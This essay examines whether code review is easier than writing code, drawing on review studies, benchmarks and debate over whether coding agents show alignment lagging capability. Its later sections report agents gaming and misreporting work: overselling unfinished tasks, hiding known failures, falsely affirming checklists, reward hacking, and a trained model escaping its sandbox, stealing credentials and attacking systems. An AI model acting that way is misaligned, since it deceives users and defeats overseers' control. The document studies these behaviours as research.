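Judging code is most clearly easier than writing it when a patch has to meet an exact specification. A reviewer does not need to understand how a sorting function works to check that its output is in ascending order and that nothing is missing. They can run the tests, try unusual inputs and ask another model to look for counterexamples. These checks do not prove that the function is always right, but they take little effort, and a failure is hard to dispute.

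For many patches, writing the specification is a large part of the work. Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a big piece of C code for an app. The customer wants to know whether it does what they need and whether it has security holes, but may not understand what they need well enough to write it down.

Judging whether code will suit later changes also requires knowing what those changes will be. In the LOG_WARNING case, the reviewer could learn from a second model that redirecting the helper to a file would leave part of each long warning on the screen, and could confirm this in a few minutes by making the change. But that test would not show whether anyone will ever want to redirect the warnings. A maintainer who plans to add a log file knows that the warnings will need redirecting. An outside reviewer, or a model given only the patch and its description, may be no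 better able to predict this than the agent that wrote the patch.

A programmer who commented on Wentworth's 2024 post said that approving a colleague's finished pull request usually takes him much less time than building the feature would have. But without knowing the full plan for the project, he often cannot tell whether it was the right feature to build. A few months after the project is finished, he can usually see how people use the feature and whether it was worth building.

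Judging may still be easier than writing in such cases. A reviewer choosing between two designs doesn't have to invent either, and may pick the better one more often than chance. But if neither the author nor the reviewer knows what changes the code will need, the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the design will suit them. Training on that approval would teach the agent what changes reviewers expect, and the reviewers may be wrong. Graders that score a patch when the agent submits it have the same limitation.

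### What a reviewer's mistakes do to the accepted code

The effect of a reviewer's mistakes is easy to work out. Let g be the share of submitted patches that are good, u the share of good patches that the reviewer accepts, and v the share of bad patches that the reviewer accepts. The share of accepted patches that are good is

gu / (gu + (1 − g)v).

As an invented example, suppose 30 of every 100 patches are good, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The reviewer then accepts 27 good patches and 21 bad ones, so 56% of the accepted patches are good. If the reviewer accepted only 10% of the bad patches, that share would rise to 79% (27 of 34). If the reviewer instead accepted every good patch but still accepted 30% of the bad ones, it would rise only to 59%. The table gives other combinations, all with 30 good patches in every 100.

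| Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Total accepted per 100 | Share of accepted patches that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48 | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 34 | 79% |
| 45% | 5% | 17 | 79% |
| 90% | 60% | 69 | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 30% |

The third row represents a reviewer who sends back anything hard to judge, as some of Wentworth's critics suggest. This reviewer rejects more than half of the good patches, but the patches they accept are as good on average as those accepted in the second row. That is a reasonable trade when an agent can easily write another patch.

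In the last two rows, the agent has become better at getting bad patches accepted. At 60%, the reviewer accepts 69 patches instead of 48, but only 39% of them are good. If acceptance is the training reward, the average reward rises from 0.48 to 0.69 while the accepted code gets worse. At 90%, the reviewer accepts good and bad patches equally often, so the review has no effect on quality.

Training can push the rate up even if the reviewer is as careful as before and the agent has no aim of deceiving anyone. Suppose 50 of the 70 bad patches have obvious flaws, of which the reviewer accepts 10%, and the other 20 have hidden flaws, of which the reviewer accepts 80%. That makes 5 + 16 = 21 accepted bad patches, or 30% as before. Now suppose the agent learns to imitate its accepted patches, so that its next batch has the same mix as the 48 that passed:

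| | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Good patches | 30% | 56% |
| Bad patches with obvious flaws | 50% | 10% |
| Bad patches with hidden flaws | 20% | 33% |
| Share of bad patches that the reviewer accepts | 30% | 63% |
| Share of accepted patches that are good | 56% | 65% |

Training has led the agent to write more good patches and has improved the accepted code. But the reviewer now accepts 63% of the bad patches, up from 30%, because most of those that remain have hidden flaws. A developer who still assumed 30% would expect 79% of the accepted patches to be good, but only 65% are.

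The outcome of later rounds depends on how often the reviewer accepts patches with hidden flaws compared with good patches. If it accepts 80% of those with hidden flaws and 90% of the good ones, the share of good patches keeps rising slowly. If it accepted both equally often, patches with obvious flaws would disappear and the share of good patches would settle at 60%, because the original 30 good patches and 20 with hidden flaws would stay in the same ratio. If patches with hidden flaws looked better to the reviewer than good ones, perhaps because ignoring an error keeps a function short, training would gradually replace the good patches with flawed ones.

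Developers who train on a reviewer's judgements therefore have to measure the reviewer's error rate again on the trained agent's patches.

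## How well people and models judge code

Leike and Wentworth argue mostly from examples such as conference papers, refrigerators and halting programs. The direct evidence on code review is mostly about how much review takes place and how many bugs reviewers find, and much less of it is about whether reviewers can tell which working code is good enough to merge.

### What human reviewers catch and agree on

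*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links greater participation in code review with fewer defects after release. This suggests that review catches some defects, although teams with many active reviewers may also write better code before review.

The share of bugs that reviewers catch is hard to measure from project records, because the records leave out bugs nobody has found. If reviewers find 60 bugs before merging and users report another 40 later, the reviewers caught at most 60%. If a further 100 bugs are still undiscovered, they caught only 30%.

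Leike expects AI assistants to help people find what they would otherwise miss. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who were given a language model's reviews found more minor problems than they did without help, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. The model's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned. A better model might point them to more of the serious bugs, so the study is evidence only against this kind of assistance.

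Reviewers also disagree: METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Part of the disagreement may have little to do with the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests from people and agents, and found that the submitter's attributes were the dominant influence on whether a project merged them. Experienced contributors may write better patches, but a merge is still a noisy record of what the reviewer thought of the code, which matters for any study that measures quality by merges.

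### A company that doubled its pull requests

Agents can increase the amount of code that needs review much faster than a company can find reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where this happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

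| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and total volume to 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved most of the additional changes without comment.

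He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. One explanation is that review remained sound, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the developers and their agents submitted code that needed less correction.

The same figures could also come from weaker scrutiny. Suppose that at first 80 of every 100 pull requests are good, and the company merges 76 of those and 9 of the 20 bad ones, then later reverts 3 of the 9. Over time, the code gets worse and the reviewers get more lenient. Only 70 of every 100 pull requests are good, and the company merges 67 of those and 18 of the 30 bad ones. If people also look less closely after the merge, they may again revert only 3. In both periods the merge rate is 85% and there are 3 reverts, but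 the number of bad changes left in the code rises from 6 to 15.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny has not collapsed. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size, and went through no more rounds of revision. In the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-authored pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They do not rule out problems that emerge more slowly, because their measures miss many defects and do not cover maintainability.

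Human review has become less common elsewhere too, though not uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come from a few very active accounts.

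### Review time when an agent writes the code

There is plenty of data on how long pull requests stay open, but it is a poor guide to how much effort reviewing takes. In open-source projects, agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds this in every month it covers, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* finds it for all five agents it examines. But pull requests from four of those agents also received more comments than human ones, which suggests that reviewers did not find them easier to review.

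Changes that nobody reviews probably account for part of the speed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI in open-source projects close without explicit review. *3100 Opinions* reports that, in projects that merge some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes had no review, compared with between 8% and 14% of human changes. The paper suggests that projects are sorting agents' changes by how risky they look. If so, they are treating many refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does, as safe to merge unreviewed. Tests can confirm that such a change breaks nothing today, but usually only a reader can judge whether the new structure is better.

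In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. This is consistent with the open-source results, because the measurement excludes any time before that review. It includes time spent waiting, so it does not show how long anybody spent reading the code.

Reviewers' accounts help explain why the work might take longer. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. Reviewers complained of pull requests with one or two thousand lines that the submitter could not explain, and one reported 30 pull requests a day for a team of six. Another described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Teams responded by limiting the size of pull requests, requiring authors to review their own code first,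 or asking them to walk a colleague through it.

Baltes and colleagues found these discussions by searching for the phrase "ai slop", so people with complaints are heavily over-represented. The posts are evidence of what bothers reviewers, but not of how common the problems are or how much time they take.

Coding agents can change what review involves. A person who writes a patch by hand normally understands it before submitting it, and the reviewer can rely on that. If an agent writes the patch and nobody reads it before review, the reviewer has to do some of the work of understanding it that the author used to do. The reviewer may also spend an hour on a patch the agent produced in ten minutes. Reviewing the patch then takes longer than generating it, but may still be faster than writing it by hand.

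### Models that look for bugs

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of model-written code. According to the summary in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), such critics caught more bugs than people working alone, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. A person and a critic working together reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone.

Current models are considerably better at this. To test them, Yang and colleagues built the CRBugBench benchmark from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Half of its 1,000 public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before the merge. The agent receives the project and the proposed change without being told that anything is wrong, and lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models then vote on whether any of the first five findings matches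 the known bug.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of these bugs. Across all 1,000 tasks, including bugs that people found only after the merge, the best score rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in about five months. Agents did worse on large and varied changes, and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. Their scores were also up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find.

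These are detection rates, so false alarms lower a reviewer's score only by taking up some of its first five comments. That limited penalty would matter little to somebody who can check each comment quickly, but it matters much more if the reviewer's verdict determines whether the code is merged or the agent that wrote it is rewarded.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) measures how often model reviewers reject correct code and how often they miss bugs in hardware design, where engineers describe circuits in code. It gives reviewers matched pairs of designs, one correct and one with a bug. Across 12 reviewers, the main failure was rejecting correct designs. On a set of especially hard pairs, the best reviewer judged both designs correctly 77% of the time. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a reviewer that rejected everything would never succeed. Reviewers also missed real bugs more often than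 artificially inserted ones, so tests that use inserted bugs make reviewers look better than they are.

Most tests of model reviewers focus on bugs because a bug either exists or does not. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) points out that the value of a review comment is less clear-cut, since it depends partly on the project's priorities and on what the code's author already knew. Good results on bugs are therefore weak evidence of how well models judge the other things reviewers are supposed to assess.

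### Comparing a patch with the known solution

A model can sometimes predict test results without running the tests. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave models an agent's patch and the official fix for the same issue, and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The models could read the project's tests, including those written for the fix, but could not run the project's code. Half of the 200 patches were correct.

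In the most effective method, the model had to fill in a structured argument by stating what each patch changes, tracing every relevant test through both, and then either giving a test on which the patches differ or explaining why there is none. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the real test results.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, with the problem statement and patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
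| Single call, with the changed files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the project, free-form reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring the project, structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Exploring the project did not help Opus until it also had to structure its reasoning. An example from Django shows why that might be. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year. In simplified form:

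```python
# first patch: pad the year to four digits, then keep the last two
short_year = format(year, "04d")[-2:]

# second patch: keep the remainder after dividing by 100
short_year = "%02d" % (year % 100)
```

With free-form reasoning, the model treated `format` as Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. The structured argument made it look up the definition. The file defines its own `format` function, which takes a date and crashes when given a number, so the first patch fails.

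The task behind the 93.0% is easier than ordinary review, although the figure seems close to what developers would need to replace test runs in training. The model has the official fix to compare with, and a simple measure of how similar the two texts are gets 73% right at the best cut-off. On 170 pairs that Ugare and Chandra had picked to be confusing, the structured method's accuracy was lower, at 88.8%, and it missed about 17% of the real differences. The paper announces an extension to cases without the test patch but reports no results for it, so it doesn't show how well the method works when nobody has written suitable tests.

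Predicting test results with perfect accuracy would not help with the quality gap. The two LOG_WARNING patches pass the same output tests, so the correct answer would be that they are equivalent.

### Reviewing proofs that are already correct

Quality is easier to separate from correctness in Mathlib, a shared library of over 1.9 million lines of formal mathematics written in a language called Lean. Lean's checker confirms that every proof is valid, so human reviewers can concentrate on whether a contribution belongs in the library. They look at names, documentation and placement, and consider whether a result duplicates an existing one or should be more general. Review is the main limit on the library's growth, and roughly 300 pull requests are waiting.

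*MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can predict these reviewers' decisions. Its dataset contains 15,895 versions of real pull requests, all of which passed the automatic build. A version counts as ready if the project merged it, and as not ready if it was revised before the merge or never merged. The models received the code and a summary of Mathlib's guidelines. In the condition with the most information, they also received automatic diagnostics and the pull request author's description. No condition included the reviewers' comments.

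The table shows results for the fullest condition. The two agents could also search the library. They judged 500 ready and 500 unready versions, while the two small models judged the whole set. In the last column, 0.5 is chance and 1 means every ready version scored higher than every unready one.

| System | Ready versions recognised | Unready versions recognised | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
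| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 12.0% | 0.61 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% | 12.0% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 0.48 |

Codex approved 92% of the versions that were ready, but it also approved most of those that weren't. It approved 87.5% of its sample overall, and half of the sample was ready, so it must have approved about 83% of the versions that weren't. Only about 53% of the versions it approved were ready, compared with the 50% expected from approving at random.

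Claude Code was somewhat better at telling ready versions from unready ones, although it looks worse in the table. This is because the benchmark counts "uncertain" and unusable answers as errors, and 44% of its answers were unusable, many because it ran out of time. By the same arithmetic, it approved 38% of the ready versions and about 23% of the unready ones, so around 62% of its approvals were right.

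Xie and colleagues ran Codex with reasoning effort set to "none" and stopped Claude Code after five minutes per version, so neither result shows what these models could do with more time to think. Later models may do better still.

The labels also limit how well any reviewer could do. Of the 4,486 unready versions, 3,687 come from pull requests that the project eventually merged. A version counts as unready whether the author later rewrote it or just improved a name, and a different reviewer might have accepted it. Some of the others failed for reasons the code does not show. Xie and colleagues examined 30 unmerged pull requests and found that only 15 had a documented technical objection visible in the supplied evidence. No Mathlib experts attempted the task under the same conditions, so nobody knows what score a good human reviewer would get.

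Xie and colleagues also checked whether the small models scored the accepted version of a pull request higher than an earlier version, since choosing between two versions might be easier than judging one. DeepSeek did so 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. However, the models scored each version separately, and the comparison did not include the agents. A strong model shown both versions might still be able to tell which one the project preferred.

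A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. In a small audit of 12 correct rejections, Codex identified the reviewers' objection in two of its three cases and part of it in the third. Claude Code identified part of it in all three of its cases. None of the six explanations from DeepSeek and a specialised theorem-proving model had a supported connection to the reviewers' objections. A developer who used such comments to guide revisions would often ask the author to fix something other than the problem the reviewers found.

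MathlibPR tests the judgement that matters for the quality gap more directly than the bug benchmarks do, and the systems did poorly on it. However, they only reviewed contributions and did not write any, so the experiment cannot show whether judging is easier for them than writing.

### The same model as author and reviewer

To test the claim directly, researchers need the same model to write and judge the code. If a strong model reviews a weak model's code, any improvement may just reflect the difference in skill.

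*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both arrangements on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It returned a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. The table also shows how many failing drafts each reviewer fixed and how many working ones it broke.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Fixed | Broken |
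|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts supports the claim. It solved 84.5% of the problems after the review, up from about 71.6% before. If it had ignored the drafts and started again, it would probably have solved about the same share as before, so it must have made some use of them. Part of the gain may come from the additional computation, since a single longer attempt might also have solved more.

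Claude Opus 4.7 did no better after reviewing its own drafts. Only 10 of them had failed, which left little room for improvement, but it fixed just three of those and broke three that worked. It also did no better when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts (89.7%) than when writing its own programs (91.4%), so letting it write the code would have been simpler.

The last row shows the harm false alarms can do. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Opus's 106 working programs while trying to improve them. A reliable judge would have returned them unchanged, even if it could not have written them itself.

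Based on the average costs that Xiang and colleagues report, self-review cost 64% as much as drafting for GPT-5.5 and 72% as much for Opus. Leike's conference reviewers, by contrast, spend about a hundredth of the time that authors do. The self-review costs include writing out a final program, so judgement alone would probably cost less. Including that step also means the experiment measures repair as well as judgement, since a model may see that a draft is wrong and still fail to fix it.

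*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models can recognise security flaws in their own code when asked only to review it. The test used 89 pieces of model-written code whose vulnerabilities an automated prover had confirmed. The models flagged 70 of them (78.7%). The paper concludes that the models know about these flaws but do not apply that knowledge while writing.

That reading is plausible, but the change of role was not the only difference. The review request also mentioned security, which gave the model a hint about what to look for, and a similar reminder in the writing request might have prevented some of the flaws. The 78.7% detection rate was also measured only on vulnerable code, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results from hardware review suggest that false alarms are a concern.

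These results suggest that models can often find functional faults in code they failed to write correctly. This advantage of checking over writing seems largest for models that make many such mistakes, and it may shrink as the mistakes become rarer and harder to see. Neither experiment had a model judge whether its own working code would be easy to maintain. People can usually check a specific claim about a bug much faster than they can write the code, but to decide whether a whole patch belongs in a project, they may need knowledge they can't get from the patch or its author.

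### Bugs that people find after the merge

The other half of CRBugBench comes closest to comparing review with later consequences. Its 500 tasks start from bugs that people reported and fixed after the code was merged. Yang and colleagues traced the corrected lines back to the pull request that introduced them, then asked the agents to review that pull request as it stood just before the merge. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs.

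The two halves were chosen so that human reviewers had missed every bug in this one and found every bug in the other, where Opus missed about a fifth. Opus's result on this half therefore doesn't mean that it is a better reviewer than the people who let those bugs through. The result still suggests that many problems that surface later are already visible in the code when somebody proposes it, at least to a reviewer that looks in the right place.

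The method can detect only consequences that end in a bug report. Suppose a project had merged the mixed LOG_WARNING version, and a developer later redirected the helper to a file. If users then reported torn messages, tracing the bug might lead back to the original patch. If the developer instead noticed the problem and spent an hour searching for similar cases, there would be no bug to trace. Yang and colleagues also filter out refactorings, where some of the extra work caused by hard-to-change code would appear.

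He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes for no more than 14 days. Kraishan's 90-day study followed merged changes but didn't record what reviewers had thought of them. None of these studies compares reviewers' predictions about maintainability with the work the code had caused months later.

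## What the coding case can show about alignment lagging capability

Suppose the quality gap is real and test-based training causes part of it. Concluding from this that alignment lags capability in AI systems generally takes three more premises:

1. The shortfall lies in what agents aim at. They could write the better code, but by default they tend not to.
2. The shortfall persists as agents become more skilled.
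3. Coding resembles the situations in which a misaligned system would do the most harm, at least in the respects that produce the gap.

The experiments with instructions support the first premise for some faults, since agents wrote better code when asked to. METR's data are too noisy to settle the second premise, and the third depends mostly on argument.

The quality gap is also an imperfect measure of a lag. It compares test results with maintainers' decisions, whereas a lag in alignment would be a difference between what an agent does by default and what it can do when its skill is fully drawn out. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 100 patches per model:

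| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 50 | 80 |
| Mergeable by default | 30 | 52 |
| Mergeable with skill fully drawn out | 42 | 56 |
| Quality gap | 20 | 28 |
| Unused skill | 12 | 4 |

The newer model has the wider quality gap but leaves much less of its skill unused. The reverse would be true of a model that passed 80, had 65 mergeable by default and was capable of 80 mergeable. Its quality gap and unused skill would both be 15.

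SlopCodeBench comes closest to measuring unused skill across models. Its anti-slop prompt lowered erosion by 0.22 for GPT-5.3 Codex, 0.23 for GPT-5.4 and 0.28 for GPT-5.5. On this measure, the newer models left at least as much skill at writing tidy code unused as the older one. But the prompt lowered verbosity less for the newer models, by 0.09 for GPT-5.4 and 0.11 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Neither measure is much evidence of whether code is easy to change.

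### Greenblatt's case that current systems are misaligned

Ryan Greenblatt makes a much broader case for the first premise in his April 2026 Redwood Research essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He argues that current systems are misaligned in the mundane sense that they oversell their work, play down or leave out problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. In his experience, this happens mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

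His evidence comes mainly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often with agents running unsupervised for a long time at the limit of their abilities. He says this probably makes the problems more common and more visible than in ordinary use. He gives no overall failure rates. Some people have told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less.

Greenblatt thinks AI systems are getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at making it good, which is close to saying directly that alignment lags capability. He attributes this mainly to training incentives on tasks that are hard to grade. The editorial notice accompanying *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong explains that training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can distinguish their results. If it cannot, looking successful is rewarded as much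 as being successful and usually takes less effort, so training tends to produce models that try to look successful.

He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it is mostly a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning, and does not think it amounts to deliberate sabotage. He is unsure how much of it would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training tasks.

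In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to asynchronous operation, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something to finish, and to allow interruptions at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. It added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

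He then told it to remove the old versions, and it failed to finish that too. The tests used the old functions, and he suggests that earlier training may have penalised changing tests or making them fail. He describes the episode as a mixture of alignment and capability problems.

A commenter reports seeing similar behaviour from Opus 4.6 several times a week. It would attribute a failing test to an older fault without checking, or say a restructuring was complete while most of the program still used the old function. It would also identify the right solution to a design problem, say it would take too much work and apply a superficial fix instead. When the commenter insisted on the proper solution, the agent usually finished it in less time than the superficial fix had taken. In these design cases, the agent clearly had the skill and had identified the better solution, although it may have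 rejected it because it overestimated the work.

### What his exception for ordinary software tasks leaves

Greenblatt sees fewer of these problems on straightforward software tasks, and he expects them to be rarer still when somebody works closely with an agent on typical programming. Most of the patches in METR's larger study were for small tasks of this kind, so his observations are not direct evidence that misaligned aims made agents write those patches badly. An agent that fixes a bug but leaves one redundant branch has completed the task and may not have overstated what it did.

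The exception fits his explanation, since tests make ordinary software tasks relatively easy to check. But tests do not check everything. Greenblatt suggests in a footnote that agents may be "lazy" on the parts of a task that a program could not grade. If this applies within a single patch, an agent would take more care over the behaviour that tests cover than over maintainability. The untidy bug fix and the abandoned conversion would then have the same cause.

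That is a plausible extension of Greenblatt's argument, but his experience is with long autonomous runs. It does not rule out that a small fix might be untidy because the agent did not know the project's conventions.

### Defects that the agent knows about

A lack of skill could explain a poor patch, but it less easily explains why an agent would leave a known defect out of its report, since writing "I have not added the interruptions" takes no programming ability. If the agent knows about the defect and can tell that the user would want to hear about it, leaving it out meets the Codex definition of misalignment, because the agent could have given the report the user wanted but gave a different one.

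Whether the coding case shows alignment lagging capability depends on whether the agent knows about the problems in its work. Greenblatt had an agent set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told him the job was done. When he found that the machines didn't work and asked about them, the agent turned out to know about the failure. In another case, he asked an agent to merge several approaches to a numerically scored problem. One approach relied on cheating, and he wasted time on the merged version before he learned this. The agent told him immediately when he asked, though a close reading of its summary would also have revealed the cheating.

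He also tried requiring agents to write a sentence, before they could stop, confirming that they had gone through a checklist. Some wrote it when it was untrue, which he describes as effectively lying. But he says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

An agent's admission when questioned is weaker evidence that it knew of an omission while working than an error message on the screen. When asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the agent compares its work with the request and may notice the omission only then. Greenblatt accepts that it is unclear how available the knowledge was while the agent was working. He also found that a model asked to look for issues sometimes took the request as a hint that there must be one.

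The value of an admission therefore depends on how often the agent says the same about work it has finished. Suppose it admits to gaps in 90% of unfinished tasks. If it also reports gaps in 10% of finished tasks, an admission multiplies the odds that something is missing by nine. If it reports them in 60% of finished tasks, the odds rise by only half. Greenblatt does not report how the two rates compare.

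An exchange in *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting* shows how hard it can be to classify errors that please the user. ChatGPT had invented quotations from a document a user had given it. Another commenter considered this a reliability problem, but the user objected that the quotations were "obviously optimized to look good to me". Errors that always make the work look better suggest that something has selected for them. But a system trained to produce likely text will also make plausible errors without any pressure to please, so such errors are weaker evidence of an alignment failure than silence about a known failure.

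Most studies of the quality gap grade the patch and ignore what the agent said about it, so they miss evidence that an agent misdescribed its work. In the LOG_WARNING case, the agent may have written the mixed version without ever noticing the hidden assumption. If Claude Opus 4.8 had noticed that some lines bypassed the helper and still told the maintainer that every warning now went through it, that would be much stronger evidence of misalignment than the code itself.

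### "Pretty aligned"

An AI company employee whom other commenters call Sam, and who sometimes says that current systems are "pretty aligned", replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He accepted that the problems were real, and after reading the essay he thought they were more common than he had before. But he argued that several worse kinds of misalignment that had seemed possible for systems this capable have not appeared. In his view, current models do not coherently pursue malign goals or seek power, and they do not scheme, which means strategically undermining their training and oversight. He added that they generally admit mistakes when asked.

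Sam regards the faults in the essay as products of simple learned rules, which makes them easier to detect and less likely to do harm beyond making the systems less useful. He complained that some people count each visible failure as bad news but don't count it as good news when an expected failure doesn't appear. But he does not think current systems are aligned enough to take over alignment research.

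Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but he finds it less encouraging than Sam does. Looking back, he would tentatively have put the chance of scheming at about 2% for models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Since he would have thought scheming so unlikely anyway, not seeing it should change his mind very little.

Suppose someone gives equal odds to alignment being easy or hard, and believes that only the hard case could produce scheming in current models. If they thought scheming had a 15% chance of appearing in the hard case, finding none lowers their probability of the hard case from 50% to about 46%. If they thought it had a 2% chance, the probability falls only to 49.5%. Both figures assume that they would have noticed any scheming.

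Greenblatt was more surprised that companies released models that obviously cheated on tasks, because he had thought the cheating would be easy to train away. Overall, he now considers the technical problem somewhat easier at a given level of capability than he used to, but he expects companies to handle it worse.

Another commenter, who broadly sided with Sam, said progress on the visible kind of misalignment was real but slower than the spread of AI into high-stakes work. This compares alignment with deployment, not capability. By this measure, a model could become steadily better aligned and still fall behind if people trusted it with important work faster than it improved. Greenblatt did not accept that alignment should be judged against the stakes of a deployment. He would rather ask whether systems are aligned enough by the time they are very capable, and whether misalignment slows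 safety work more than it slows other AI research.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether agents are pursuing anything. It describes the behaviour in Greenblatt's catalogue as more like a reflex, because the behaviour continues even with users who plainly dislike it, whereas an agent trying to impress them would adapt. A reflex can still be misalignment on the Codex definition if the agent is able to do what the user wants. But it gives less reason to expect that more capable agents will find new and better ways to mislead people.

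In the same discussion, Wei Dai argued that innocent mistakes caused by missing skill could be a more serious safety problem than overselling, because people can already see overselling in everyday tasks and developers might remove it. They could then be left with systems that try hard and seem aligned, but whose solutions to difficult alignment problems only look right, both to people and to the systems themselves.

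### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the production environments it uses to train models on code. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models in the study that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other, more serious ways, without anyone training them to. He adds that researchers have begun to find ways of limiting this. One is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly permit the cheating, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of a wider pattern of bad behaviour.

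Anthropic has since followed this up with a deliberately extreme case. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version without this training never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned in evaluations with no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the task at hand.

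Both studies support the idea that a faulty reward can lead a capable model to use its skill for something its users do not want. They also suggest a way that coding could affect higher-stakes work, even if the two are not alike. If habits learned on coding tasks spread, errors that do little harm in the code itself could have serious effects elsewhere.

But these models had learned to cheat their graders. There is less reason to expect attacks or deception from an agent that writes messy code but passes its tests without cheating. Nobody in either study trained a model on correct but hard-to-maintain code to see how its behavior would generalize. Qi and colleagues also chose environments because the models could hack them, as a plausible stand-in for what training might look like if Anthropic had not worked to prevent cheating. The results therefore support inferring a general alignment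 lag from poor code only where agents game the reward, which does not seem to account for most of the measured quality gap.

### Why code may be an easy case

People tend to discover bad code eventually, and they can usually repair it. A project can revert a patch or rewrite a function, but nobody can undo a theft of credentials. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay distinguished tasks whose results later become clear from those whose results stay in dispute. Whether code works becomes clear in production, but experts may still disagree after two years about whether a line of alignment research was any good.

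Maintainability falls between the two, because an awkward design causes real problems that are hard to trace to one patch. Coding work is also not always low-stakes. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes sabotaged code in its case studies of frontier models failing as autonomous agents. Sabotaging code is a different failure from neglecting tidiness, and fixing one may do little to fix the other.

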